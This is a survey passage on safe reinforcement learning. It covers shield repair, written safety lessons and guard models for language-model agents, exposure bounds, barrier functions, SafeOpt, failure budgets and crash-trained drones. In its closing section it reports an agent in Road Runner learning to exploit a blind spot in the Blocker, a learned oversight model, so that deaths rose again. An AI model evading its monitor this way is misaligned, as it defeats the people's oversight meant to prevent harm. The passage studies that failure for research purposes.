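$$\mathbf{G}(\text{high water}\rightarrow\mathbf{X}\,\text{pump}),\qquad \mathbf{G}(\text{methane}\rightarrow\mathbf{X}\,\neg\text{pump}).$$

These guarantees conflict if high water and methane occur at the same time, so the designers assume that they never do. A checker compares each step with the assumptions. If both dangers do appear together, the checker pauses the agent and starts a repair.

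A program that learns logical rules from examples first weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. Another program then checks whether a controller could still keep every guarantee. If so, the guarantees stay as they are. If not, that program returns a strategy by which the environment could force a violation, and the learning program uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees. For the mine, the pumping rule becomes

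$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{high water}\wedge\neg\text{methane})\rightarrow\mathbf{X}\,\text{pump}\big).$$

The system computes a new shield from the repaired rules and resumes. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired rules allow everything the old ones did and fit the observed events, and that a controller exists that can satisfy them.

They trained agents while the original assumption held and then tested them with methane and high water occurring together. A DQN with a repairing shield kept the repaired rules in every episode, with an average reward of −765. A DQN whose fixed shield enforced both original rules kept them throughout training but failed in every test episode, with a reward of −747. A fixed controller built from the repaired rules also succeeded in every episode, but its reward was only −1,018 because it could not learn when pumping was cheapest.

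The second test again used Seaquest, but oxygen began to run out twice as fast below a certain level. Shields built for the original rate failed in almost every episode. The repairing shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen in every episode and dropped only the trips to divers that could no longer be completed safely. It scored 59 on average, compared with 76 for a shield built with the correct rate from the start, though both scores varied a lot between runs. Two constrained learning methods without a shield also always kept the submarine from running out of oxygen, but they scored only about 20.

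Weakening a rule as little as possible does not determine which rule to weaken. A logically similar repair would keep the pumping rule and switch the pump off for methane only when the water is low. This would also remove the conflict, but the pump would then run in explosive gas. An engineer can catch such a choice because the repair is written out, but only if there is time to read it before the agent continues.

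For the robot in the room, the shield might assume that the distance sensor registers every obstacle. The crash into the glass door disproves this. If the specification can refer to places, the repair could add an exception for that doorway, and the new shield would keep the robot away from it. But if the specification can refer only to sensor readings, a clear reading no longer rules out an obstacle anywhere. The guarantee "never collide" may then be impossible to keep, and the repair would weaken it to cover only obstacles that the sensor registers. That would make the rule accurate again without making the robot any safer near glass.

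### Written lessons for language-model agents

Agents built on large language models can store rules in ordinary language. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, developed a system that revises such rules after every task and leaves the model that performs the tasks unchanged. It keeps five kinds of record:

- a safety prompt with general principles
- a memory of past experiences that feedback has confirmed
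- procedures for dealing with recurring risks
- permissions for high-risk actions
- instructions for using the verdicts of a *guard*, a separate model that judges whether an action is safe

After each task, the system receives a record of the agent's actions and feedback on whether the outcome was safe and the task complete. It writes a lesson based only on these, leaving out task names and exact examples so that the lesson applies more widely. The lesson affects only later tasks. At longer intervals, the system also retrains the guard on individual decisions and their outcomes, penalizing it more for approving an unsafe action than for blocking a safe one.

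Cheng and colleagues ran it on a fixed sequence of 1,024 tasks from two safety benchmarks, some of which included attacks on the agent.

| System | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed | Safe and completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 74.7% | 22.7% | 19.2% |
| Initial rules and guard, never updated | 28.4% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Rules updated, guard fixed | 18.0% | 75.2% | 67.2% |
| Rules and guard updated | 14.0% | 76.1% | 70.0% |

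Most of the improvement over the fixed version came from the written lessons, which reduced unsafe outcomes by about 10 percentage points and raised task completion by 31. Retraining the guard reduced unsafe outcomes by another 4 points, but it only began to help in the second half of the sequence. The strongest competing method, which also revises written safety rules, had 24.1% unsafe outcomes and completed 63.9% of the tasks.

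The gain in completed tasks suggests that the agent did not become safer simply by refusing more work. But the feedback came from the benchmarks, which define what counts as unsafe. An agent working in a company would rarely get such reliable feedback after each task, and wrong feedback could be stored as a lesson and cause violations in later tasks. The rules are also weaker than a shield's, because much of the stored text is only advice, which the model can misread or fail to follow. About one task in seven still ended in an unsafe outcome.

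## How many failures a learner needs

Conservative safety critics and the shields that Tappler and colleagues learned from falls became useful only after repeated failures. Those experiments don't show whether an agent that learns from damage ever stops needing more of it. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that receives only a damage signal can find every unsafe action after a finite expected number of trials. They measure the risk of learning this way as *exposure*, the number of times the agent takes an unsafe action, whether or not damage follows.

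### Why unsafe actions are easier to find than the best one

Suppose the robot can choose among several separate routes to the dock, each with a fixed probability of a crash. Researchers call this problem a *multi-armed bandit*, after a row of slot machines with unknown odds.

To find the best route, the robot has to compare average rewards. If one route earns 0.80 on average and another 0.81, the robot needs thousands of trips to tell them apart, and an unlucky streak can always make the better one look worse. So it has to keep checking the inferior routes, and the number of checks grows without limit, though only logarithmically with the number of trips.

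A learner can identify an unsafe route without comparing it to others. If "safe" means that a route never causes damage, one crash proves the route is unsafe. Castellano and colleagues build their theory on this difference.

### One crash and out

The simplest rule is to keep trying the remaining choices and drop each one the first time it causes damage. If choice $a$ causes damage with probability $\mu_a$, it takes $1/\mu_a$ trials on average until the first damage. The expected exposure up to any time $t$ is therefore at most

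$$\mathbb{E}[E_t] \le \sum_{a\ \text{unsafe}} \frac{1}{\mu_a}.$$

With three unsafe choices whose damage probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, this is 2 + 5 + 10 = 17 unsafe trials. Only three of them cause damage, because the rule drops each unsafe choice after its first crash. It never drops a safe choice.

The robot also makes trials that cause no damage between failures. Suppose three of ten choices are unsafe, and the robot picks at random from those it has not yet found to be unsafe. At first, each pick is unsafe with probability 3/10, and an unsafe pick causes damage with probability at least 0.1, so finding the first unsafe choice takes at most about 33 rounds on average. Finding the second takes at most 45 more and the third at most 80 more, for a total of at most about 158.

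Rare dangers take much longer to find. A choice that causes damage one time in a thousand takes an average of 1,000 trials to detect, though the robot still crashes only once. There is a 37% chance that the choice causes no damage in its first 1,000 trials, and a 5% chance that it causes none in 3,000. Until it causes damage, the robot cannot distinguish it from a safe choice. The bound depends on probabilities that the designers do not know, as Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada acknowledged in *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020), an earlier paper on the same problem. The robot will eventually drop every unsafe choice, but it cannot tell when it has done so.

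### When some damage is acceptable

On a real floor, every route may have some small chance of a crash, in which case the first-crash rule would eventually eliminate them all. The designers can instead set a limit $\mu$ and count a choice as unsafe only if its damage probability exceeds $\mu$. A single crash then doesn't prove that a choice is unsafe, so the robot needs a statistical test.

Castellano and colleagues adapt the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. It compares two explanations of a choice's record so far: that the damage probability is $\mu$, or that it is $\mu-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a margin the designers choose. After $n$ trials with $k$ damaging events, the choice has the score

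$$\Lambda = k\log\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon} - (n-k)\log\frac{1-\mu+\varepsilon}{1-\mu}.$$

The robot drops the choice once $\Lambda \ge \log(1/\alpha)$. Wald's original test can also accept a choice and stop, but this version can only reject, so the robot keeps monitoring every choice it has not dropped.

With $\mu=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.05$, each crash adds 0.69 to a choice's score, each harmless trial subtracts 0.054, and the learner drops the choice when its score reaches 3.0. That takes five crashes in a row, or twelve over 100 trials.

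The test eventually drops every unsafe choice. It keeps any choice with a damage probability of $\mu-\varepsilon$ or less with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Castellano and colleagues give the following bound on the expected number of trials for an unsafe choice:

$$1+\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\mu-\varepsilon)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{kl}$, measures how much each trial helps distinguish the two explanations. In the example it is 0.0207, so the bound is about 146 trials per unsafe choice.

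This bound is slightly too low because its proof treats the last trial as an average one, but only a damaging trial can push the score over the threshold. The error is clearest as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\mu$ and the test becomes the first-crash rule. For a choice with a damage probability of 0.1, that rule needs ten trials on average, but the formula gives one. Replacing the 1 in the formula with $\log\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}\big/\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\mu-\varepsilon)$ corrects the error and raises the bound from 146 to 179, so the exposure is still finite.

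The table shows how the settings affect the number of trials when $\mu = 0.1$. The test is not guaranteed to keep choices whose damage probability falls within the range in the last column.

| $\varepsilon$ | $\alpha$ | Published bound | Corrected bound | No promise between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 1,180 | 1,270 | 8% and 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 224 | 257 | 5% and 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 146 | 179 | 5% and 10% |
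| 0.05 | 0.20 | 79 | 111 | 5% and 10% |
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 37 | 55 | 2% and 10% |

Reducing exposure therefore means discarding more safe choices. Castellano and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 choices whose damage probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 20%, so about half were unsafe, and averaged 16 runs for each setting. Larger values of $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ led to fewer unsafe trials, but the robot discarded more safe choices. In a similar simulation in the 2020 paper, most unsafe choices needed fewer trials than the bound because many had damage probabilities well above the limit. At the settings of the worked example, a choice that causes damage 20% of the time lasts only 31 to 39 trials.

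The measured losses are incomplete because they cover only choices at or below $\mu-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, they exclude about 250 of the 500 safe choices, those between 5% and 10%. Above 7.2%, the average trial raises the score, so the test is certain to drop the choice eventually. This removes nearly 140 choices that meet the designers' limit.

Tolerance also leads to more crashes. Under the test, a choice just above the 10% limit causes damage about 15 times or more before the robot drops it, compared with once for any unsafe choice under the first-crash rule.

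### The barrier function

When an agent crosses a room, an action can be unsafe because it makes a later risk of damage unavoidable. Castellano and colleagues represent this with a *barrier function* $B^*(s,a)$ that has two possible values. It is 0 if, after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the agent can still avoid damage forever with certainty, and $-\infty$ if some chance of damage remains whatever the agent does next.

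The agent starts with a table in which every entry is 0. After each transition from $s$ to $s'$ with damage signal $d$, it applies the update

$$B(s,a) \leftarrow B(s,a) + \log(1-d) + \max_{a'} B(s',a').$$

If there was damage, $\log(1-d)$ is $\log 0 = -\infty$, and the entry becomes $-\infty$. The same happens without damage if every action in the new state is already at $-\infty$. Otherwise the entry doesn't change. An entry at $-\infty$ stays there, even if the damage report was false, so new experience cannot overwrite what was learned from an old crash as it did in the DQN.

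The barrier's update takes the maximum over the next actions, so the barrier, unlike a safety critic, does not depend on how well the agent currently drives. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), the first paper to use the barrier, points out that a barrier computed for a poor policy can be $-\infty$ in many places where the best policy would be safe.

Castellano and colleagues also show that an agent can learn the barrier separately from reward. They define an action's value as its expected reward plus the barrier, which is $-\infty$ if damage is possible and 0 otherwise. The agent can learn the barrier before it has a task, then search for reward among the remaining actions. No finite reward can offset $-\infty$, so designers have no penalty to tune.

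### A car too fast to stop

Suppose a car drives towards a wall. At each step it either brakes, which lowers its speed by 1 metre per step, or keeps its speed. It then moves forward by its new speed and crashes if it reaches the wall. The table shows five states, with the distance to the wall first.

| State | If it brakes | If it keeps its speed | Actions marked $-\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m, speed 2 | Crash | Crash | Both |
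| 2 m, speed 4 | Crash | Crash | Both |
| 3 m, speed 3 | 1 m, speed 2 | Crash | Both |
| 6 m, speed 4 | 3 m, speed 3 | 2 m, speed 4 | Both |
| 10 m, speed 4 | 7 m, speed 3 | 6 m, speed 4 | Keeping speed |

Two crashes mark both actions at 1 metre. At 3 metres, keeping speed causes a crash. Braking there causes no immediate damage, but it leads to the state at 1 metre, where neither action prevents a crash, so the update marks braking too the next time the agent tries it. At 6 metres, both actions lead to states from which a crash is certain, so the agent can mark both actions without a crash at that step.

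The chain ends at 10 metres. If the car brakes there, it reaches 7 metres at speed 3 and can still stop. The agent therefore marks only keeping speed as unsafe, and it has found the last point at which it must brake. Five crashes are enough to mark nine unsafe actions, without anyone having to guess a fear radius or a discount.

The order of the trials matters. If the agent brakes at 3 metres before it has marked both actions at 1 metre, it learns nothing from that trial and has to repeat it later.

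### The bound for sequences

For a finite set of states $S$ and a finite set of actions $A$, Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe state–action pair is at most

$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log\big(|S||A|+1\big).$$

Here $\rho$ is a lower bound on all nonzero transition probabilities. The *lag* $L$ is the maximum number of steps between an unsafe action and the damage it causes. In the car example, $L$ is 3.

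The factors involving $|S||A|$ and $\rho$ come from the sampling: the agent draws a pair at random from $|S||A|$ possibilities, and an unsafe pair, once drawn, is detected with probability at least $\rho$. The logarithm appears because the last few pairs take many draws to find. The factor $L+1$ appears because the marks spread backwards from the crash, and the proof completes each group of states before moving to the preceding one.

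The expected exposure has the same bound, since it cannot exceed the number of samples. This bound is very cautious because it counts every sample as unsafe. Castellano and colleagues call their bound loose and use it mainly to show that the number is finite. The bound has to be about four times as large to hold with 95% probability instead of on average.

The number of samples needed to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best possible return grows as $|S||A|/\big((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2\big)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is $10^8$ samples for each state–action pair, before constants and logarithms. The barrier needs only 60 with a lag of 5 and $\rho=0.1$, but this advantage shrinks with $\rho$. If a wheel slips once in a million steps and that slip causes the crash, then $\rho=10^{-6}$ and the barrier needs 6 million.

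Under the strict definition of safety, an action with a one-in-a-million chance of damage is as unsafe as driving straight into a wall. If every action carries such a chance, the agent has no safe policy. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, relax the definition by allowing a fixed number of damaging events in each trajectory.

### Single transitions and real driving

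The proof assumes that the agent can sample single transitions. At each step, the algorithm picks an unmarked state-action pair at random, puts the agent in that state, takes the action once and ends the trial. Testing the brakes at 6 metres and speed 4 does no harm, because the trial ends at 3 metres with the car intact. A real car would carry on and hit the wall, even if the agent had already marked every action at 3 metres.

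The number of crashes is still limited in continuous driving. Suppose that no run begins in a state where every action is marked, and that the agent takes a marked action only when it has no unmarked one. In any run that ends in a crash, the last unmarked action either caused the crash or led to a state where every action was marked. In both cases the update marks that action. Each crash therefore adds at least one mark, so there cannot be more crashes than unsafe state–action pairs. For the car, the limit is nine crashes instead of five.

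### The room experiment

Castellano and colleagues tested the barrier on a simulated robot in a square room with 5-metre sides and an obstacle in the middle. The robot moved at a constant 0.5 metres per second and chose a new heading every half second. They divided the room into a 21 by 21 grid of positions and gave the robot eight possible headings and eight actions, which makes 28,224 state–action pairs.

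The robot first learned the barrier without any task, over two million episodes. Each episode began in a random state and ended at a collision or after 100 steps. At each step, the robot chose at random among the actions it had not marked.

The agent then had to reach a circle on the other side of the obstacle. One agent used the barrier and considered only unmarked actions. The other used ordinary Q-learning, which keeps a table of expected returns, with a penalty of 100 for a collision. The team tested each agent on 100 trajectories after 20,000 training episodes and again after 50,000. The agent with the barrier reached the goal in all 100 both times, while the ordinary agent reached it in 49. When both succeeded, the agent with the barrier was usually faster.

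The comparison leaves out the collisions in the first two million episodes. That phase was 40 times as long as the longest task training, and Castellano and colleagues do not report how many of its episodes ended in a collision. If just one in a hundred did, the robot hit something 20,000 times before the comparison began. The experiment shows that a finished barrier makes a task easier to learn, but not that learning the barrier reduces the total number of collisions.

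The agent with the barrier also kept further away from the obstacle, possibly in part because of the grid. Each cell contains many positions, and a crash from any of them forbids that action throughout the cell. Near the obstacle, this would forbid some actions that are safe from other positions in the cell. A finer grid would reduce these errors but take longer to fill in.

### Continuous states

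A table cannot hold an entry for every exact position and speed. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, replaced the table with a neural network that labels each action safe or unsafe. They assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

An action is unsafe if it causes damage or leads to a state in which every action is unsafe. A network that labels every action unsafe satisfies this rule, because every action then leads to a state whose actions are all labeled unsafe. The table avoids this problem because its entries all start at 0 and change only on evidence. In a network, one crash can also change the labels of nearby safe states, and these wrong labels can then justify each other.

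The 2024 paper proves that this is the only false solution. Every other solution describes a region that the agent cannot enter from outside and where it can stay safe for ever. To keep the network away from the false solution, the team always included some examples known to be safe.

The test problem was a simulated pendulum that had to stay above the horizontal. The known safe examples came from a small area around the upright position. After every ten episodes, the network was trained until it reproduced all its labels. Over five runs, it had significantly fewer failures during training than an established safety critic, even though the critic received the exact distance to failure and the network received only a yes-or-no signal. After training, the network's policy was almost always safe. The critic matched this only at its most cautious thresholds, which left the pendulum fewer actions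 to choose from. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small problem, and the theory describes the solutions without giving a limit on how many failures occur before the network reaches them.

More recent work on continuous control has the same gap. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) learn safety and reward in one joint value. They prove that, for finite sets of states and actions, learning converges in the limit to a policy that is always safe. In their simulated control tasks, violations were close to zero in tests after learning.

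### Later bounds

If the designers accept a set probability of violation, there is now a lower bound as well as an upper one. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study policies whose total cost may exceed a limit with at most a given probability. They compare the learned policy with the best one that stays below that probability by a margin $m$. Apart from logarithms, the number of samples needed is proportional to

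$$|S||A|\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,m^2}\right).$$

The left-hand term is the number of samples needed to find a good policy, and the right-hand term is the number needed to make sure that it is safe. In the worst case, no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer samples. A margin one tenth as large requires a hundred times as many samples for safety, for the same reason that a small $\varepsilon$ required so many in the sequential test. Even so, with $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and a margin of 0.01, the right-hand term is only a hundredth of the left-hand term.

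This supports the view that safety is easier to learn than the best behaviour, even without the strict yes-or-no definition. But Lu and Yi also assume that the learner can sample any transition it chooses, that each action has only a few possible outcomes, and that a planner can solve the resulting optimisation problem.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the violations themselves. Its algorithm may use unsafe policies during an initial estimation phase. After that, with high probability, it uses only policies that meet the constraints. The total violation is then at most a constant times the length of the first phase, however many episodes follow.

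An algorithm can also have a finite bound without causing damage deliberately. The algorithm in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) stays inside a set of states it has certified as safe, and enlarges the set as it gathers measurements. It finishes exploring after at most $D|S|N$ steps, where $D$ is the length of the longest shortest path between two states in the set and $N$ is the number of measurements a state needs. *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2024) also aims for safety throughout each episode, with random transitions and only a yes-or-no safety signal.

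Every bound that relies on damage assumes that the agent can try again afterwards. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop this assumption and let the agent consult a mentor. They prove that, in general, an algorithm either asks for help indefinitely or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions, the agent can do nearly as well as the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds that such an agent never observes how probable a catastrophe was, only whether one occurred. The first-crash rule has no more information than that, but it can wait for a crash because the agent can try again afterwards.

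## Spending failures or avoiding them

The first-crash rule allows every choice at the start and removes those that cause damage. A learner can instead start with one choice known to be safe and add others as evidence accumulates. This causes less damage but takes more trials, and it can permanently exclude the best choices.

### Expanding from one safe setting

SafeOpt, which aims for no failures, was the first of a family of expanding algorithms, according to the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021). Sui, Gotovos and colleagues designed it for problems where even one bad trial is unacceptable (*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, 2015). One of their examples was electrical stimulation after a spinal cord injury, where a badly chosen pattern can cause pain.

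The designers supply at least one safe setting, a threshold $h$ that the score of every trial must reach, and a limit $L$ on how quickly the score can change between similar settings. After each trial, SafeOpt updates a Gaussian process, which gives a lower bound $\ell(x)$ on the score of each setting $x$. A new setting $x'$ counts as safe if some setting $x$ in the current safe set satisfies

$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

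where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two settings.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used SafeOpt to tune flying robots, starting from a controller that already flew safely. Suppose the controller has one adjustable number, its score must not fall below 20, and changing the number by 1 changes the score by at most 100. Trials at the starting value of 1.0 give a score of at least 80. Every value within $(80-20)/100 = 0.6$ of 1.0 is therefore safe, so the robot may try 1.6. If the score there is at least 50, the safe range extends to 1.9, and if the score at 1.9 is at least 30, it extends to 2.0. The steps shrink as the score approaches the threshold, and the robot finds the limit without crashing.

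In each trial, SafeOpt tests the setting whose result is most uncertain, choosing among settings that might be the best so far and settings whose results might enlarge the safe set. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designers choose, no trial falls below the threshold, and that SafeOpt eventually finds a setting within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it can safely reach. Halving $\varepsilon$ at least quadruples their bound on the number of trials.

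This guarantee depends on $L$. If the score could actually change by 200 per unit, the robot might fail at any value above 1.3. If the designers choose a much larger $L$ to be careful, the safe set hardly grows. Sui and colleagues note that SafeOpt can also work without $L$ by relying on the Gaussian process alone, but safety then depends entirely on how well that model describes the real system.

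### What an expanding learner cannot reach

Suppose the score falls below 20 between 2.1 and 2.35 but rises to 85 at 3.0. SafeOpt will never try 3.0, however many trials it runs, because it cannot cross the unsafe gap. Sui and colleagues show that no algorithm that measures scores only to within some error can certify a setting beyond the region it can reach in safe steps. *BOATS* (2024), which applies the method to thermoacoustic control, describes the same difficulty when the safe settings form separate regions.

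In tests on 100 random functions, SafeOpt very rarely sampled below the safety threshold. An ordinary search algorithm with no safety limit did so repeatedly, but on average it found better settings than the best one SafeOpt could reach.

Expansion also needs similarity between choices. With the ten separate routes from the bandit example, a safe trip along one route provides no information about the other nine, so an expanding learner would use its first route forever. A learner using the first-crash rule would find all three unsafe routes after three crashes. On the robot's controller, it could also jump straight to 3.0, but the rule would not prevent it from trying 2.3 first.

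Even among the settings it can reach, safe Bayesian optimization uses many trials to test the edge of the safe set rather than the settings that look best. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that an algorithm that only explores keeps sampling near the border until the safe set stops growing, then continues measuring the border before turning to the interior. An algorithm that only looks for the best setting may stop expanding the safe set before reaching the best safe setting. The paper's method therefore alternates between exploring and looking for the best setting.

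### A budget of failures

Some machines can survive a limited number of failures. An industrial drill may break several bits while an algorithm looks for faster settings, and the gain in speed may be worth the broken bits. SafeOpt would not make use of the failures allowed, while ordinary constrained optimisation methods do not count their failures and may exceed the limit.

*Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) lets designers set a *failure budget* $B$ and a number of trials $T$. Its algorithm, *failures-aware excursion search*, models the objective and the constraints with Gaussian processes, as in the jumping-robot experiments by some of the same researchers. It needs no safe starting point. It looks for settings where the objective could plausibly cross the level of its estimated optimum, and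 after every trial it adjusts how much risk it accepts.

The adjustable parameter $\rho$ sets how likely the next trial must be to be safe. When $\rho$ is above 0.5, the algorithm considers only settings that meet this requirement. When $\rho$ is 0.5 or lower, it may try any setting, but it multiplies each setting's promise by its probability of being safe. This lets it jump to a distant region without repeatedly testing places that have already failed. It always uses this riskier search until it finds its first safe region.

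To keep $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the algorithm works with $z=\Phi^{-1}(\rho)$, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. After each trial it replaces $z$ with

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \frac{f}{b}\,(z_{\text{safe}}-z) + \frac{b}{2k}\,(z_{\text{risk}}-z).$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the trial failed and 0 otherwise, $b$ is the number of failures now left in the budget, and $k$ is the number of trials left. The targets $z_{\text{safe}}=2.33$ and $z_{\text{risk}}=-2.33$ correspond to $\rho=0.99$ and $\rho=0.01$. A failure pulls $\rho$ up, and more strongly as the budget runs down. The last term pulls $\rho$ down after every trial, and more strongly when many failures remain for few trials. (One sentence in the paper associates a large remaining budget with a large $\rho$, which is the wrong way round.)

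Take a budget of 10 failures in 100 trials, with $\rho$ starting at 0.10, so $z=-1.28$. If the first trial fails, 9 failures and 99 trials remain, and

$$z = -1.28 + \frac{2.33+1.28}{9} + (-2.33+1.28)\,\frac{9}{198} \approx -0.93,$$

which gives $\rho\approx 0.18$. If the first trial succeeds instead, $\rho$ falls to 0.09. The table follows an unlucky run in which every one of the first nine trials fails.

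| Failures so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required safety $\rho$ | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The fourth failure raises $\rho$ above 0.5, so the algorithm becomes cautious if it has found a safe region by then. A failure that leaves only one more in the budget raises $\rho$ to about 0.99 from almost any earlier value, because with $b=1$ the middle term closes the whole gap to $z_{\text{safe}}$.

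The algorithm then gradually becomes less cautious. With one failure left in the budget and 80 trials to go, it starts taking risks again after about 60 trials in a row without a failure, when $\rho$ falls back below 0.5. This makes sense because an unused failure has no value at the end. $\rho$ drops to 0.01 at once if more failures than trials remain, and stays at 0.99 if the budget is empty.

The last rule does not guarantee that failures stay within the budget. Even with a perfect model, 50 more trials, each with a 99% chance of being safe, would have a 39% chance of including at least one failure.

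Marco and colleagues tested the algorithm on two standard mathematical functions, Hartman with six inputs and Michalewicz with ten. They added a constraint that scattered separate unsafe areas across the input space. Each method had 100 trials and a budget of 10 failures, and the team repeated each test 50 times. *Regret* is the gap between the best safe result a method found and the best possible one.

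| Method | Regret, Hartman 6D | Safe trials, Hartman 6D | Regret, Michalewicz 10D | Safe trials, Michalewicz 10D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures-aware excursion search | 0.09 | 90% | 0.70 | 28% |
| Predictive entropy search with constraints | 0.14 | 61% | 0.74 | 16% |
| Expected improvement with constraints | 0.33 | 68% | 0.75 | 15% |

On Hartman 6D, the lead over expected improvement is clear. The lead over predictive entropy search is small compared with the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance.

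The paper reports safe trials as a percentage of the 100 trials allowed, but the two rival methods had to stop when they used up their failure budget. A run with 61 safe trials and 10 failures counts as 61% safe, although 86% of its 71 trials were safe. The new method's advantage therefore lay mostly in spreading its failures over more trials. In ten dimensions it completed only 28 safe trials, so typical runs must have ended early or exceeded the failure budget.

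The team also tuned the four parameters of a controller for a simulated cart-pole. A trial failed if the cart moved too far from the centre, which on a real machine would trigger an emergency stop and require a person to reset it. The experiment was repeated ten times, with 15 failures allowed in each run of 100 trials, and the failures-aware search found a better controller than the same two rivals did.

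### Crashing a cheap machine on purpose

Designers can also make each failure cheaper. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) crashed a small hobby drone 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments over about 40 hours of flying. A protective hull kept the rotors from hitting anything, and replacement hulls were so cheap that the researchers considered the cost of a crash negligible.

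The drone took off, chose a random direction and flew straight until its accelerometer registered an impact. It then returned to its starting point and chose another direction. The researchers didn't steer it by hand because a pilot's habits would have influenced which objects it hit. After training a first policy, they used it to collect more difficult crashes, which happened when the policy made a mistake.

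They labelled the camera images from the beginning of each flight as safe to fly towards and those from just before the impact as unsafe, and discarded the ones in between. This labelling works like a fear radius with a gap, and the gap removes the most doubtful labels. A neural network then learned to predict from a single image whether the drone should continue straight ahead. To steer, the drone also ran the network on the left and right parts of the image and turned towards the side that looked safer.

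The table gives the average distance flown before a collision across five flights in each place. The comparison method estimated distances from the camera image using a network trained on about 220,000 indoor examples. The human pilots saw only the drone's camera image.

| Test site | Used in training? | Distance estimates | Trained on crashes | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass door | No | 3.1 m | 27.9 m | 84.0 m |
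| Office floor | Yes | 14.0 m | 54.0 m | 99.9 m |
| Building entrance | Yes | 13.4 m | 42.3 m | 119.6 m |
| Hallway | No | 24.9 m | 115.2 m | 95.7 m |
| Hallway with chairs | No | 25.5 m | 86.9 m | 69.3 m |
| Hall with right-angled turns | No | 11.6 m | 22.4 m | 70.6 m |

Crashes can provide information that distance estimates miss. The drone that relied on distance estimates flew into a glass door almost at once, because the estimates treated the glass as open space. The drone trained on crashes had hit glass before, and it flew nine times as far. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that it had learned to recognise visual features of glass, though they did not test this directly.

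The drone flew further than the human pilots in two places it had never seen, so at least some of what it learned carried over. But five flights per site is a small sample, and the comparison does not show how many of the 11,500 crashes were necessary. The method also uses supervised learning with a fixed steering rule, so the network never had to learn how to recover once the drone was close to an obstacle.

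Low-damage crashes are easiest to arrange on a small, light machine. Recovery RL applied the same idea on a smaller scale with its recorded violations. But thousands of such examples could not be collected with a full-sized car, and even one collision with a pedestrian would be unacceptable.

### Stopping just before the catastrophe

A person who watches the agent can label dangerous actions before they cause damage. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions and then permanently took over from the researcher.

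The team chose what counted as a catastrophe in each game. In Pong, the paddle was supposed to stay away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, the player was not supposed to shoot its own barriers. Agents trained without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of these games, while those trained with it caused none, either while the human was overseeing them or afterwards. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, oversight cut the death rate by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

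An early Blocker for Road Runner failed because the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by going on to the second. After 16 million frames, the agent learned that if it waited in the top right corner, the Blocker no longer detected the danger. The death rate then rose almost to its level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20.

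The human time required is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times m \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for each observation, $m$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophe examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, for a total of about 4.4 hours. After the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $m$ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that was this careful from the start would have taken about 110 days.

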